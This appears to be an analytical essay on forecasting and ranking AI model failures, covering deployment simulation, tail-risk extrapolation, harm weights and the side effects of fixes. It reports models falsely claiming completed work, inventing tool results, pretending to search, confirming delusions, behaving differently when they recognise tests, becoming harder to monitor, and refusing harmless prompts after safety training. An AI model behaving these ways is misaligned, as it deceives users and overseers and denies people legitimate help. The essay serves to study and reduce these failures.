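All of this requires traffic from the model in question, which an unreleased model doesn't have. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation that uses conversations with the previous model instead. Williams and colleagues pick a user's message at random from recent traffic, cut the conversation off after it, and have the new model write the next reply. A classifier based on GPT-5 checks each reply for twenty known problems, and the share of replies with a given problem is the forecast of that problem's rate after release. An automated audit also searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers run the same classifier on real traffic and compare the results with the forecasts.

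The sample contained about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files, so the rates are less informative about office work and programming.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April. These came after the release, so they could not inform it, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

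According to OpenAI, the median error was a factor of 1.5. If a problem occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or 6.7. Some errors were far larger. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Forecasting the direction of change is easier. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by at least half between releases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and OpenAI's tests on hard prompts did so in 7. Three of the tests' six misses were on extremism, where the models tied because none had failed any prompt. The gap is narrower when smaller changes are included, with the simulation correct in 20 of 27 cases and the tests in 16.

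The simulation did not clearly beat the simple assumption that the new model would fail as often as the old one. Its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were better for 11 of the 20 problems but no better on average under the scoring rule the team had registered. It did better where rates had changed a lot, beating that assumption in 8 of 11 comparisons.

All these rates use the same denominator, so they can also show whether the forecast would have ranked the problems correctly. These were the five most frequent in GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

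| Problem | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have done work it had not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hiding uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |

The simulation detected the threefold rise in false statements about tools, which was not visible in the old model's rates. But it ranked fabricated facts fourth, when they actually ranked first. A developer that relied on the forecast alone would have started by fixing hidden uncertainty.

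An error of this size could put A and B in the wrong order. If each forecast is too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, A's could be from 33,000 to 75,000 and B's from 27,000 to 60,000, while the true counts differ only by a factor of 1.25. As a rough guide, suppose the errors are independent and log-normal, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. Then the forecast would put A and B in the right order about 60% of the time. For the order to be right 90% of the time, the larger count would have to be about three times the smaller. The error of 21 times suggests that the gap would need to be larger still.

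Much of the error may be avoidable. When Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations, the rates still differed from those in real use, so the difference came from the simulated environment rather than a change in what users asked. They estimate that without this difference, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Tool use is especially hard to simulate because an agent may make hundreds of calls to files and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the harm the simulation is meant to predict. The researchers instead had another language model invent plausible tool responses, with access to the original conversation and a copy of the code. A second model then did no better than chance at telling real runs from simulated ones.

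Outsiders can run a weaker version with public chats. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* Averaged over models, most forecasts were within a factor of about three of ChatGPT's real rates. Errors were about 37 times larger for problems tied to agents' work, which these older chats rarely include.

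The forecasts also depend on the classifiers, some of which read the model's written reasoning to tell whether it knew a claim was false. If a new model's reasoning reveals less, the classifier may miss more failures, making the failure rate seem to fall. This could have affected the results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra had about half as many flags for serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI says Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, so some of the drop could come from missed failures. To find out, a developer would have to measure the classifier's sensitivity separately on each model.

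### Why test failure rates cannot stand in for real ones

As the figures for sexual content and extremism showed, GPT-5.4's failure rates on deliberately hard prompts differ widely from its rates in ordinary use. OpenAI warns of this in the model's system card. Multiplying a test rate by traffic would put the same proportional error into the estimated number of affected conversations.

If h is the share of real replies that are as hard as the test, then

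real rate = h × rate on hard cases + (1 − h) × rate on all other cases

Multiplying the test rate by the whole of the traffic assumes that h is 1. In Williams and colleagues' figures for GPT-5.4, the size of the resulting error differs from one problem to the next:

| Problem | Failures on hard prompts | Failures per 100,000 real replies | Test rate divided by real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
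| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,230 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 0% | 11.4 | none |

The tests rank violence well above sexual content, but in real use sexual content is eight times as common. Because the tests don't all overstate their problems by the same factor, they get the order wrong as well as the counts. The figures also limit h. Replies as hard as those in the violence test can make up at most one in 1,230 of all replies, because a larger share would by itself produce more failures than the classifiers found.

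Converting test results into real rates is possible in principle. Williams and colleagues fitted a separate line for each problem, using the test and production rates of only three earlier models, which is very few for fitting a line. This method predicted 53.9 failures per 100,000 replies for sexual content, about half the true rate, and 0.7 for non-violent wrongdoing, where the true rate was 11.4.

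Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional test runs as tests, but only about 5% of real or simulated conversations. A low failure rate in a test may therefore understate how often the model fails with users.

### Problems too rare to appear in the sample

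OpenAI says that Deployment Simulation can't be expected to measure problems rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At 10.2 million messages a month, a problem at that threshold would still affect 51 messages a month.

A problem can exist even if a sample contains no cases of it. Sheahan and Carroll point out that a problem with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples. A sample of that size with no cases therefore rules out rates much above 3 in 100,000, provided the classifier would have caught the problem. In 10.2 million conversations, there could still be about 300 cases a month.

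Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling here too, by sampling more of the conversations in which failures are likely and then correcting for their real share of all conversations. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies a related idea to a single query and estimates failure probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Such corrections can't help with a failure that depends on a new feature, because no old conversation contains the situation that triggers it.

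Jones and colleagues extrapolate instead. For each query in a test set, they estimate the probability that the model's answer will be bad, even if no bad answer has yet appeared. They then look at how this probability grows among the riskiest queries, from the top one in 100 to the top one in 1,000, and extend the trend. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, their method assumes that for large n

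−log(−log Q(n)) = c + d × log n

The constants c and d are fitted to the ten riskiest queries in the test set. The forecast values of Q(n), together with the measured probabilities of ordinary queries, give the chance of at least one failure in a larger deployment.

For requests for dangerous information, 86% of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Forecasts of the chance that a particular harmful answer would appear at least once in a deployment started from 1,000 queries and were typically off by a factor of about 20. Because each fit uses only ten points, the result also depends on which queries were in the test set.

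Their experiments covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, and they assumed that users would keep asking the same kinds of questions. The forecasts also had no error bars. Such forecasts can show a developer that a severe failure is likely to happen somewhere, even if testing never produced one. They are much less useful for ranking. If two forecasts can each be wrong by a factor of ten, the problem that looks rarer could be the more common one unless the forecasts differ by more than a hundredfold.

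## Weighting affected cases by harm

Even an accurate count of affected conversations treats them all as equally bad. A user who loses a minute to a needless question counts as one case, and so does a user who loses a spreadsheet. A developer can account for the difference by giving each type of failure a harm weight, a number for how bad one affected case is relative to a reference case. Multiplying the affected count by this weight gives the harm-weighted count.

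Problem A affects 50,000 conversations a month and problem B affects 40,000. When cases are weighted by harm, B ranks above A if each case of B is more than 1.25 times as harmful as a case of A (50,000 / 40,000).

Cases of the same problem also differ from one another, so the developer can sort them into grades of severity and give each grade its own weight:

harm-weighted count = volume × (rate₁ × weight₁ + rate₂ × weight₂ + …)

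Here rate₁ is the share of the domain's conversations with a case of the first grade, and so on. Suppose all of A's cases and nine-tenths of B's have a weight of 1, and the remaining tenth of B's are worse and have a weight of w. B's average weight is then 0.9 + 0.1w, which exceeds 1.25 when w is above 3.5. If w is 20, B's harm-weighted count is 116,000, more than twice A's, and the worst tenth of B's cases accounts for most of it.

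Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking of fixes, because doubling every weight doubles every total. The hard part is finding ratios that other people would accept.

### Weights from public surveys

Public health researchers weight cases by harm using the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which puts death and illness on one scale. A death counts as the number of years the person could still have expected to live, and a year of illness counts as a fraction of a year lost. That fraction is the disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. To find the burden of a disease, researchers multiply the number of people living with it by its weight and add the years lost to early deaths.

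For a disease with several grades, studies of disease burden average the grades' weights by the share of cases in each grade. *The contribution of general medical conditions to the non-fatal burden* does this for disorders in Denmark. This average is the same sum over grades as in the formula above.

The first large set of weights, from 1996, was based on ten health experts' ratings of 483 states of health. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* notes that critics objected to letting so few people set the weights. The latest sets use answers from more than 60,000 members of the public in many countries.

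These surveys ask people to compare states of health, not to name a number for each. *Burden of Depressive Disorders by Country, Sex, Age, and Year* reports that for the 2010 weights, 14,710 people in five countries and another 16,328 online read plain descriptions of two states, picked at random from 220, and chose the healthier one. The more people agree on a choice, the further apart the two states are in severity. A statistical model uses the share of people choosing each state to place the states on a scale. The scale has no natural endpoints, so the researchers also asked people to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that prevent illness, and used the answers to place the states between 0 and 1.

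*How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* used the same method with 37,318 respondents. The weights ran from 0.004 for mild anaemia to 0.707 for an untreated spinal cord injury at the neck, so one year with the injury counts for as much as about 177 years with mild anaemia. That ratio is imprecise because the interval for anaemia runs from 0.001 to 0.009. Of the 226 health states that could be compared with the 2013 global weights, 55 had weights that differed by more than a factor of two. A difference that large would be more than enough to reverse the order of A and B.

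A developer could adapt the method by describing two bad conversations and asking respondents which user ended up worse off. It might not need tens of thousands of respondents, since Haagsma and Charalampous (2024) used 3,994 in *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*. The wording would need care, because Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015) found in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* that disability weights are sensitive to details in the descriptions.

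They also found that people gave almost the same answers whether a condition was temporary or chronic. Duration therefore has to be counted separately, as in the DALY, which multiplies the weight by time. Likewise, a survey about how bad it is to hold a false belief picked up from a chatbot wouldn't distinguish a belief that lasts an afternoon from one that lasts a year. The developer would need to estimate how long the effects last, and conversations seldom contain that information.

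### Weights from prison sentences

Another approach is to borrow weights that a public body has already set. Sherman, Neyroud and Neyroud's *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index* (2016) did this for crime, weighting each offence by the number of days in prison that English and Welsh sentencing guidelines give as the starting point for someone with no previous convictions. For homicide this is 15 years, or 5,475 days. If the starting point is a fine, the weight is the time it would take to earn the money at the minimum wage. The first full index covered about 700 offences, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index (CCHI)*, and its makers updated it in 2020.

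These are some of the figures that Sherman and colleagues give for 2011/12:

| Offence | Recorded offences | Weight in days | Harm-weighted count in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop theft | 308,326 | 2 | 616,652 |
| Burglary of a home | 245,312 | 20 | 4,906,240 |
| Robbery | 74,688 | 365 | 27,261,120 |
| Rape | 16,038 | 1,825 | 29,269,350 |
| Homicide | 553 | 5,475 | 3,027,675 |

Shop theft is the most common of these offences but ranks last by harm. Rape made up 0.5% of the recorded crimes in the full list but about a quarter of the harm-weighted total, more than any other offence. Between 2002/03 and 2011/12, the number of crimes fell by 37%, but the harm-weighted total fell by only 21%, partly because recorded rapes rose while thefts from vehicles fell by more than half.

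The authors wanted an index that the police would adopt, so they required weights that came from a democratic process, gave the same result for the same harm everywhere, and cost almost nothing. They rejected the sentences that courts impose because these depend on the offender's record and on which crimes are in the news. They rejected maximum sentences because these reflect rare, extreme cases, and victim surveys because these miss rare, grave events, including homicide.

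They also left out crimes that the police or shop detectives find for themselves, such as drug possession. The recorded number of these crimes depends on how hard someone looks. Similarly, if a developer monitors one problem closely and learns of another only through complaints, the first will seem more common whatever the weights are.

No legislature has set penalties for bad chatbot replies, so a developer would have to build its own harm scale. The ranking depends heavily on the ratio between the scale's highest and lowest weights. In the crime figures, there were about 558 shop thefts for every homicide, so homicide ranks above shop theft only if its weight is more than 558 times as large. On the Cambridge scale, it is about 2,700 times as large.

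Other scales give the opposite order. Judges in Pennsylvania use one that runs from 1 for a minor misdemeanour to 14 for murder. If shop theft scored 1, its total harm would be about 40 times that of homicide. In an American survey from the 1980s, members of the public gave offences scores from 0.2 to 72.1, a ratio of about 360. Even if shop theft had the lowest score and homicide the highest, shop theft would still do about one and a half times as much harm in total. Both scales rate murder far above shoplifting, but not by enough to offset the much larger number of thefts.

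### Grades of harm in conversations with Claude

Anthropic has graded a large sample of chatbot conversations by severity, but without giving the grades weights. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They use the term for cases in which an assistant leads users to false beliefs (reality distortion), to value judgements that aren't their own (value judgement distortion), or to actions that don't fit their values (action distortion).

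A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe for each type. For reality distortion, the grades mean roughly the following:

| Grade | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| None | Gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings |
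| Mild | Flatters the user or lets minor factual errors pass |
| Moderate | Supports questionable beliefs or gives biased information |
| Severe | Confirms delusions or supplies made-up information |

In one group of severe cases, users described ordinary events, such as technical glitches, as proof that people were watching them, and Claude confirmed this belief over 30 to 50 exchanges or more. A mild case of action distortion might be a user asking whether to send a message now, while in a severe case the user hands over many decisions in different areas of life.

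Severe reality distortion occurred in 0.076% of Claude conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. They assume the 100 million and call it conservative, given that ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users. They expect other assistants to have different rates, so the 76,000 illustrates scale and doesn't describe any actual product.

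Milder cases were much more common. The table uses the rates from the chart Anthropic published with its summary of the study. If a mild case has a weight of 1, the last two columns give the weight a severe case would need for severe cases to do as much total harm as the others.

| Type of distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Severe weight to equal mild cases | Severe weight to equal mild and moderate cases, if moderate counts as 5 |
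|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 22 | 48 |
| Value judgement | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,000 | 29 | 76 |
| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 128 | 393 |

For reality distortion, the first of these weights is 1,300 / 60, or about 22. It seems plausible that confirming someone's delusion is more than 22 times as bad as leaving a wrong statistic uncorrected. If so, a developer that wants to reduce reality distortion should worry more about the severe cases than the mild ones, even though they are about 22 times rarer. For action distortion, the developer would have to believe that one severe case is worse than 128 mild ones, which is a much stronger claim.

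The weights also decide which type ranks first. Action distortion is the most common when every case counts as one, at about 3.0% of conversations, against 2.2% for reality distortion. If each grade is five times as bad as the one below, so that the weights are 1, 5 and 25, action distortion still leads. If each grade is ten times as bad, with weights of 1, 10 and 100, reality distortion leads. The order changes when each step is worth a factor of about nine. (This assumes that a severe case of one type is as bad as a severe case of the other, which the shared label doesn't guarantee.)

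Grading mistakes matter more once the grades have weights. When the researchers compared Opus 4.5 with human raters on 50 conversations, it gave the same grade 74% of the time and was within one grade 96% of the time. Even one-grade mistakes can add up, because moderate cases of reality distortion are about five times as common as severe ones. If the classifier graded one in 20 moderate cases as severe, these mistakes would make up more than a quarter of the cases graded severe. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, each would also count for ten times what it should. Checking the severe cases by hand would limit these mistakes and take little work, since a sample of 100,000 conversations would contain only about 77 severe cases of reality distortion.

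The grades also reflect the stakes. The classifier's instructions let it grade a single bad reply about health or safety as moderate, while on a trivial subject that grade requires a sustained pattern of bad replies. If the developer then gave a whole domain such as healthcare more weight for its higher stakes, it would count them twice.

### Which domains have the most harm

Rates also differ greatly by subject. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for disempowerment in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on healthcare and wellness. (Anthropic's description of its chart gives about 9.5% and 5.6%.) The rate was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

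A rate of "below 1%" for software is too imprecise for a ranking by count. At a full 1%, affected software conversations would make up 0.4% of all traffic, and relationships would need 5% of traffic to match them. But Anthropic's chart shows that the software rate is near zero, which makes the share needed much smaller. At 0.1%, for example, relationships would need only 0.5% of traffic.

To rank domains by harm, a developer would need a separate rate for each grade in each domain. The domain rates here combine moderate and severe cases, so two domains at 5% could have very different harm-weighted counts. If moderate cases have a weight of 10 and severe cases 100, the average weight is 11.8 in a domain where one flagged case in 50 is severe, and 28 where one in five is. One conversation can also belong to several domains, so adding up the domain totals would count some harm more than once.

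### Potential harm and observed harm

Most of these figures are for potential harm. Sharma and colleagues saw only single conversations and usually couldn't tell what a user truly valued or did next. A conversation counts as severe if it could seriously mislead someone, whether or not it did.

They also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 in the sample, users said they had adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by confronting people they thought were conspiring against them. In 0.018%, or about 270, users sent messages that Claude had drafted and came back to say they regretted it. The researchers found no such signs for value judgements.

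Ranking by signs of actual harm puts reality distortion ahead of action distortion, reversing the earlier order. Moderate or severe potential for action distortion appeared in 0.90% of conversations, against 0.49% for reality distortion. But about one in ten of the reality cases showed signs of actual harm, compared with one in 50 of the action cases. Among domains, relationships had the highest potential, but Anthropic's chart shows slightly more observed harm in conversations about society and culture, at 0.65% against 0.57%.

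A weight for potential harm should therefore include the chance that the harm occurs:

weight of a potential case = chance of harm × weight of the harm

If the observed shares were the true chances of harm and the harms were equally bad, a flagged case of reality distortion should count about five times as much as a flagged case of action distortion.

The observed shares are probably too low, and by different amounts for each type, because they miss harms that people never mention to Claude. Someone may regret sending a drafted message and never tell Claude, while someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy may keep talking about it for weeks. Part of the gap between the two types may therefore only reflect which harms people talk about. Ranking by potential has the opposite weakness, since it can rank conversations highly even if they rarely hurt anyone.

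Asking users right after a conversation doesn't solve this. Among conversations rated thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher approval rate than average. Approval was below average when users showed regret over something they had done, but users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still approved. If a developer based its harm weights on these ratings, it would treat confirming a delusion as helpful.

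### Scores that multiply ranks

Engineers often have to set priorities before they have measured any rates, so they rate each fault on a scale instead. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which carmakers have used since the late 1960s, a team lists the ways a part or process could fail. It traditionally gave each one a score from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect before it reaches the customer. The product of the three was the risk priority number:

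risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Quality Digest (2020) describes two faults. The first scores 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection, and the second scores 3, 8 and 10. Multiplying the scores gives 240 for both, but the first fault can kill the customer and the second can at most cause minor annoyance.

The error comes from multiplying scores that are only ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose each step on the severity scale means ten times the harm, and each step on the occurrence scale means ten times the frequency. A fault that scores 4 on both has a product of 16, so it ranks above a fault that scores 2 for severity and 7 for occurrence, which has a product of 14. But the second fault's true harm-weighted count is ten times as high, because its scores add up to 9 instead of 8. On scales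 like these, a team should add the scores.

An AI developer who multiplied by the detection score would also account for caught failures twice. In a factory, the score allows for defective parts that inspectors catch before shipping, but a failure rate measured on real conversations already leaves out the failures the developer caught earlier.

Carmakers have since moved away from the risk priority number. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), from the German car industry's quality body, explains that a joint handbook with its American counterpart replaces the number with an action priority. Teams still score severity, occurrence and detection, but then look up the combination in a table that puts severity first, then occurrence, then detection, and gives a priority of high, medium or low. If the priority is high, the team must either act or record why its existing controls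 are good enough, according to Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, a software vendor's guide. SAE International (2021) has added the method to its own FMEA standard.

The table separates potentially fatal faults from annoying ones, but it still relies on weights, because whoever filled it in had to decide how much more often a minor fault must occur to get the same priority as a serious one. The table also leaves dozens of faults tied at the same level, so a developer with ten high-priority problems still doesn't know which to fix first.

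Risk matrices, which are grids that assign a priority to each combination of frequency and severity, have the same limits. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) observed that many organisations had adopted them although little research had tested whether they improve decisions. According to the summary of his findings that Talbot reproduces, a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can also give very different risks the same rating, or rate the smaller of two risks higher.

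Cox found that risk matrices are most misleading when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that common problems are mild and severe ones are rare. Using a matrix could then be worse than choosing at random. The disempowerment study found this pattern within each type of distortion, so Cox's warning is relevant to behaviour problems.

Suppose a small matrix defines a problem as "frequent" if it affects at least 1% of conversations and "grave" if its harm weight is at least 10. Problems that are both get high priority, problems that are only one get medium, and the rest get low.

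| Problem | Cases per 100,000 conversations | Weight | Harm-weighted count | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below both limits | 900 | 9 | 8,100 | Low |
| Rare but grave | 10 | 12 | 120 | Medium |
| Frequent but trivial | 1,500 | 1 | 1,500 | Medium |

The lowest-priority problem does more than five times as much harm as either of the others. When frequent problems are mild and severe ones are rare, most problems fall in or just outside the medium cells, and the matrix ranks those just outside last. A developer that already has estimates of rates and weights should multiply them, because sorting them into categories first only loses information.

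### Outcomes too rare to count

For very rare and very grave outcomes, such as a conversation that helps someone carry out an attack, the ranking depends almost entirely on the weight. If one in every 100 million conversations leads to such an outcome, the expected count at 10.2 million conversations a month is about 0.1. To outrank problem A, the outcome would have to be about 490,000 times as bad as one of A's cases.

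Whether the rare outcome is bad enough to reach the threshold depends as much on the harm in the trivial case as on the harm in the grave one. On the DALY scale, a death that costs someone 40 years of life counts for 10,000 times as much as a year of mild anaemia, using the Japanese weight for anaemia. If each of A's cases did as much harm as that year of anaemia, the rare outcome would need to cause 49 such deaths to reach the threshold. If A's cases were a thousand times milder, a single death would be 20 times the threshold. Few people have firm intuitions about whether a flattering reply is as bad as a year of mild anaemia or a thousandth as bad.

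The rate is no easier to estimate. A weight of 49,000 would be enough if the rate is one in ten million, but the weight would have to be 4.9 million if the rate is one in a billion. Jones and colleagues found that forecasts of rare failures can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Experience with the product helps little, because at the assumed rate it would still have a 29% chance of going a year without a case.

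When a case occurs, a monthly harm-weighted count jumps from zero to a very large number, then falls back. Police forces have a milder version of this problem because a few extra offences with high weights can noticeably change a small force's total. Sherman and colleagues suggest averaging over five years when using the index to divide up funding. For an outcome expected about once a year, five years would still give only about six cases, and no developer could wait that long, so its ranking has to use the estimated risk rather than the number of cases so far.

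Some systems take the gravest outcomes out of the ranking. Even under the old risk priority number, any fault with a severity of 9 or 10 needed attention, whatever its overall score. This keeps a low frequency score from hiding a lethal fault. Taken literally, the rule could also use up the whole budget, since someone can imagine a catastrophic version of almost any failure. To avoid this, a team can record why existing controls are adequate, so it must examine every grave fault but doesn't have to keep working on it. An AI developer can similarly keep a separate list of catastrophic outcomes with its own budget, and rank everything else by harm-weighted count.

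### Whether weights hide value judgements

A common objection to weighting is that it makes an ethical choice look like a measurement. A harm-weighted count of 116,000 appears as objective as an affected count of 40,000, but someone had to decide that certain cases were 20 times as bad as others. The surveys in Japan and elsewhere show that populations can disagree about such choices, and a developer's staff may have views that its users don't share.

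Sherman and colleagues answer that using a plain count is also an ethical choice, because it gives every case the same weight, whether a shop theft or a murder. Hardly anyone believes those crimes are equally serious, and few would believe that confirming a delusion is no worse than leaving a wrong statistic uncorrected. If every choice of weights is a value judgement, the developer might as well choose weights it can defend.

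Unweighted counts aren't neutral, but they give every case a weight of one, which nobody can adjust to get the ranking they want. With harm weights, a developer that prefers to work on action distortion could say that each grade is five times as bad as the last, one that prefers to work on reality distortion could say ten times, and both would sound reasonable. A developer can guard against this by registering its weights before it sees the counts, as Williams and colleagues did with their forecasts.

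Weighting by harm also gives people a reason to understate severity. Sherman and colleagues concede that their index could tempt police to record murders and rapes as lesser offences, although these crimes are rare enough that auditing them would be fairly cheap. A team judged on its harm-weighted count would be similarly tempted to grade severe conversations as milder, which is another reason to have someone outside the team check the grades.

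Adding up weighted cases also assumes that enough small harms can outweigh one grave harm, which some philosophers deny. A plain count takes this further, since any two trivial cases outweigh a single case, however terrible.

A developer can often avoid choosing exact weights by publishing the ratio of harms at which the order of the fixes changes. For A and B, readers then only have to judge whether a case of B is more than 1.25 times as bad as a case of A. If B made users lose data and A made the model ask for needless confirmation, almost everyone would agree that it is, without having to settle whether the true ratio was 50 or 5,000. If both problems were kinds of flattery, reasonable people could disagree about whether the ratio was above 1.25, and the developer would have to choose between the fixes on other grounds.

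## Counting what a fix would remove

A developer might do more good by fixing problem B, even though problem A affects more conversations. The affected count is what a perfect fix would remove, and real fixes remove only part of it. If the best available fix for A removes 20% of its 50,000 monthly cases, it prevents 10,000, while a fix for B that removes 80% of its 40,000 prevents 32,000. If cases of A and B are equally harmful, A's fix would have to remove 64% of its cases to do as much good as B's.

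Fixes also last for different lengths of time, and some of them cause new failures. The fix yield takes account of both:

fix yield = volume × rate × harm weight × proportional reduction × time in force − harm created

The proportional reduction is the share of cases that the fix removes. The time in force is how long the fix keeps working before a new model or a change to the product replaces it. Suppose B's fix lasts three months, until the next model arrives, while A's lasts a year. B's fix then removes 96,000 cases altogether and A's removes 120,000, so A's has the higher yield.

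A fix can create enough harm to cancel its benefit. Suppose the fix for A makes the model more cautious, and it now wrongly refuses to help in 0.1% of the 10 million conversations in A's domain. That adds 10,000 bad conversations a month. If a wrongful refusal is as bad as a case of A, the fix has no net benefit.

At equal weights, a fix loses its whole gain when the new failures reach

break-even side-effect rate = failure rate × proportional reduction

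For A this is 0.5% × 20%, or 0.1%. For B it is 20% × 80%, or 16%. Ranking by count favours large domains with low failure rates, and in those domains even a rare side effect can outweigh the benefit. (The 16% applies only if B's fix leaves other domains alone. If it caused refusals across the whole product, 0.31% would be enough to cancel its gain.)

A side effect that rare is hard to notice before release. If the true rate is 0.1%, a test with 200 harmless prompts has an 82% chance of showing no wrongful refusals. The developer would need about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

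### Refusals and regressions after a fix

Some measured side effects are far larger than 0.1%. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers trained two small models to resist jailbreaks, prompts written to get round safety training. When they trained the larger model only on such prompts, the share of jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 11.5% to between 2.1% and 3.1%, but the share of plain, harmless prompts it refused rose from 4.5% to between 32% and 36%. The same amount of training on other data did not explain the rise.

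If one prompt in 100 is a jailbreak attempt, this training would prevent about 9 harmful answers and add about 2,900 needless refusals per 10,000 prompts. The fix would be worth making only if a harmful answer were more than 300 times as bad as a needless refusal. Help with a weapon may be that bad, but an insult is unlikely to be.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains why the refusals spread. Each training step that makes a model more likely to refuse a dangerous prompt also changes its response to prompts it processes similarly. The model is therefore likely to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous too. In a small Qwen model, this tendency appeared early in training.

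OpenAI has had to correct in the other direction. Its *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) reports complaints that the model's predecessor, GPT-5.2 Instant, refused safe questions and sounded preachy. When asked to help with the trajectory of a long-distance archery shot, the older model began with a long explanation of what it couldn't do, while the new one started directly on the problem.

The new model also did worse on some of OpenAI's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) gives these results on deliberately hard prompts, here turned into failure rates:

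| Type of content | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 7.4% | 13.4% |
| Self-harm | 7.7% | 10.5% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 16.8% | 7.9% |

OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies about self-harm in online experiments with the model, and it relied on separate safeguards in ChatGPT to limit sexual content. The number of bad conversations a fix would remove is still unknown. OpenAI calls the drop in needless refusals significant but doesn't give a number, and the failure rates on hard prompts don't show how many real conversations got worse. It's also unclear whether the work on refusals caused the regressions, since the model also changed in other ways.

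Fixes for sycophancy carry a different risk, because they may also make a model ignore users who are right. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models adopt a position when the user endorses it and when a reliable source does. In half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the endorsed one was right. The two rates rose and fell together across models, with a correlation of 0.90 among those with public weights.

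The trade-off varies by method, though. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes a test in which models had answered 1,000 questions wrongly and the user then suggested the right answer while admitting to being unsure. Models trained with the paper's method accepted 65% to 80% of these corrections, depending on the model, and still resisted wrong suggestions well. A model prompted to reason step by step accepted 75%, but it gave in to wrong suggestions much more readily. To count the harm a sycophancy fix creates, a developer needs this acceptance rate before and after the fix and the number of conversations in which the user is right.

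### Fixes that reach beyond their target

A fix can also remove cases that nobody counted when choosing it. This may have happened when Anthropic's work on relationship guidance coincided with less sycophancy in other domains. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether fixes for ten behaviour problems spread in this way. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods for small open models and score them on several benchmarks per problem.

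For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also helped on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. For example, training against gender stereotypes in reference letters also reduced stereotypes in short scenes about two people. The methods the researchers chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. This suggests that a developer who trains and tests on one narrow set of examples may get a fix that works only on those examples.

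The improvements probably made the models worse at following precise instructions, such as a required format. Scores for this fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within its margin of error, so the methods passed the researchers' check for lost abilities. But with only 200 prompts, that check could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points, and drops in all ten cases are unlikely to be due to chance. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall about once in 1,000 times, or somewhat more often in practice because the tests share prompts and some of the models.

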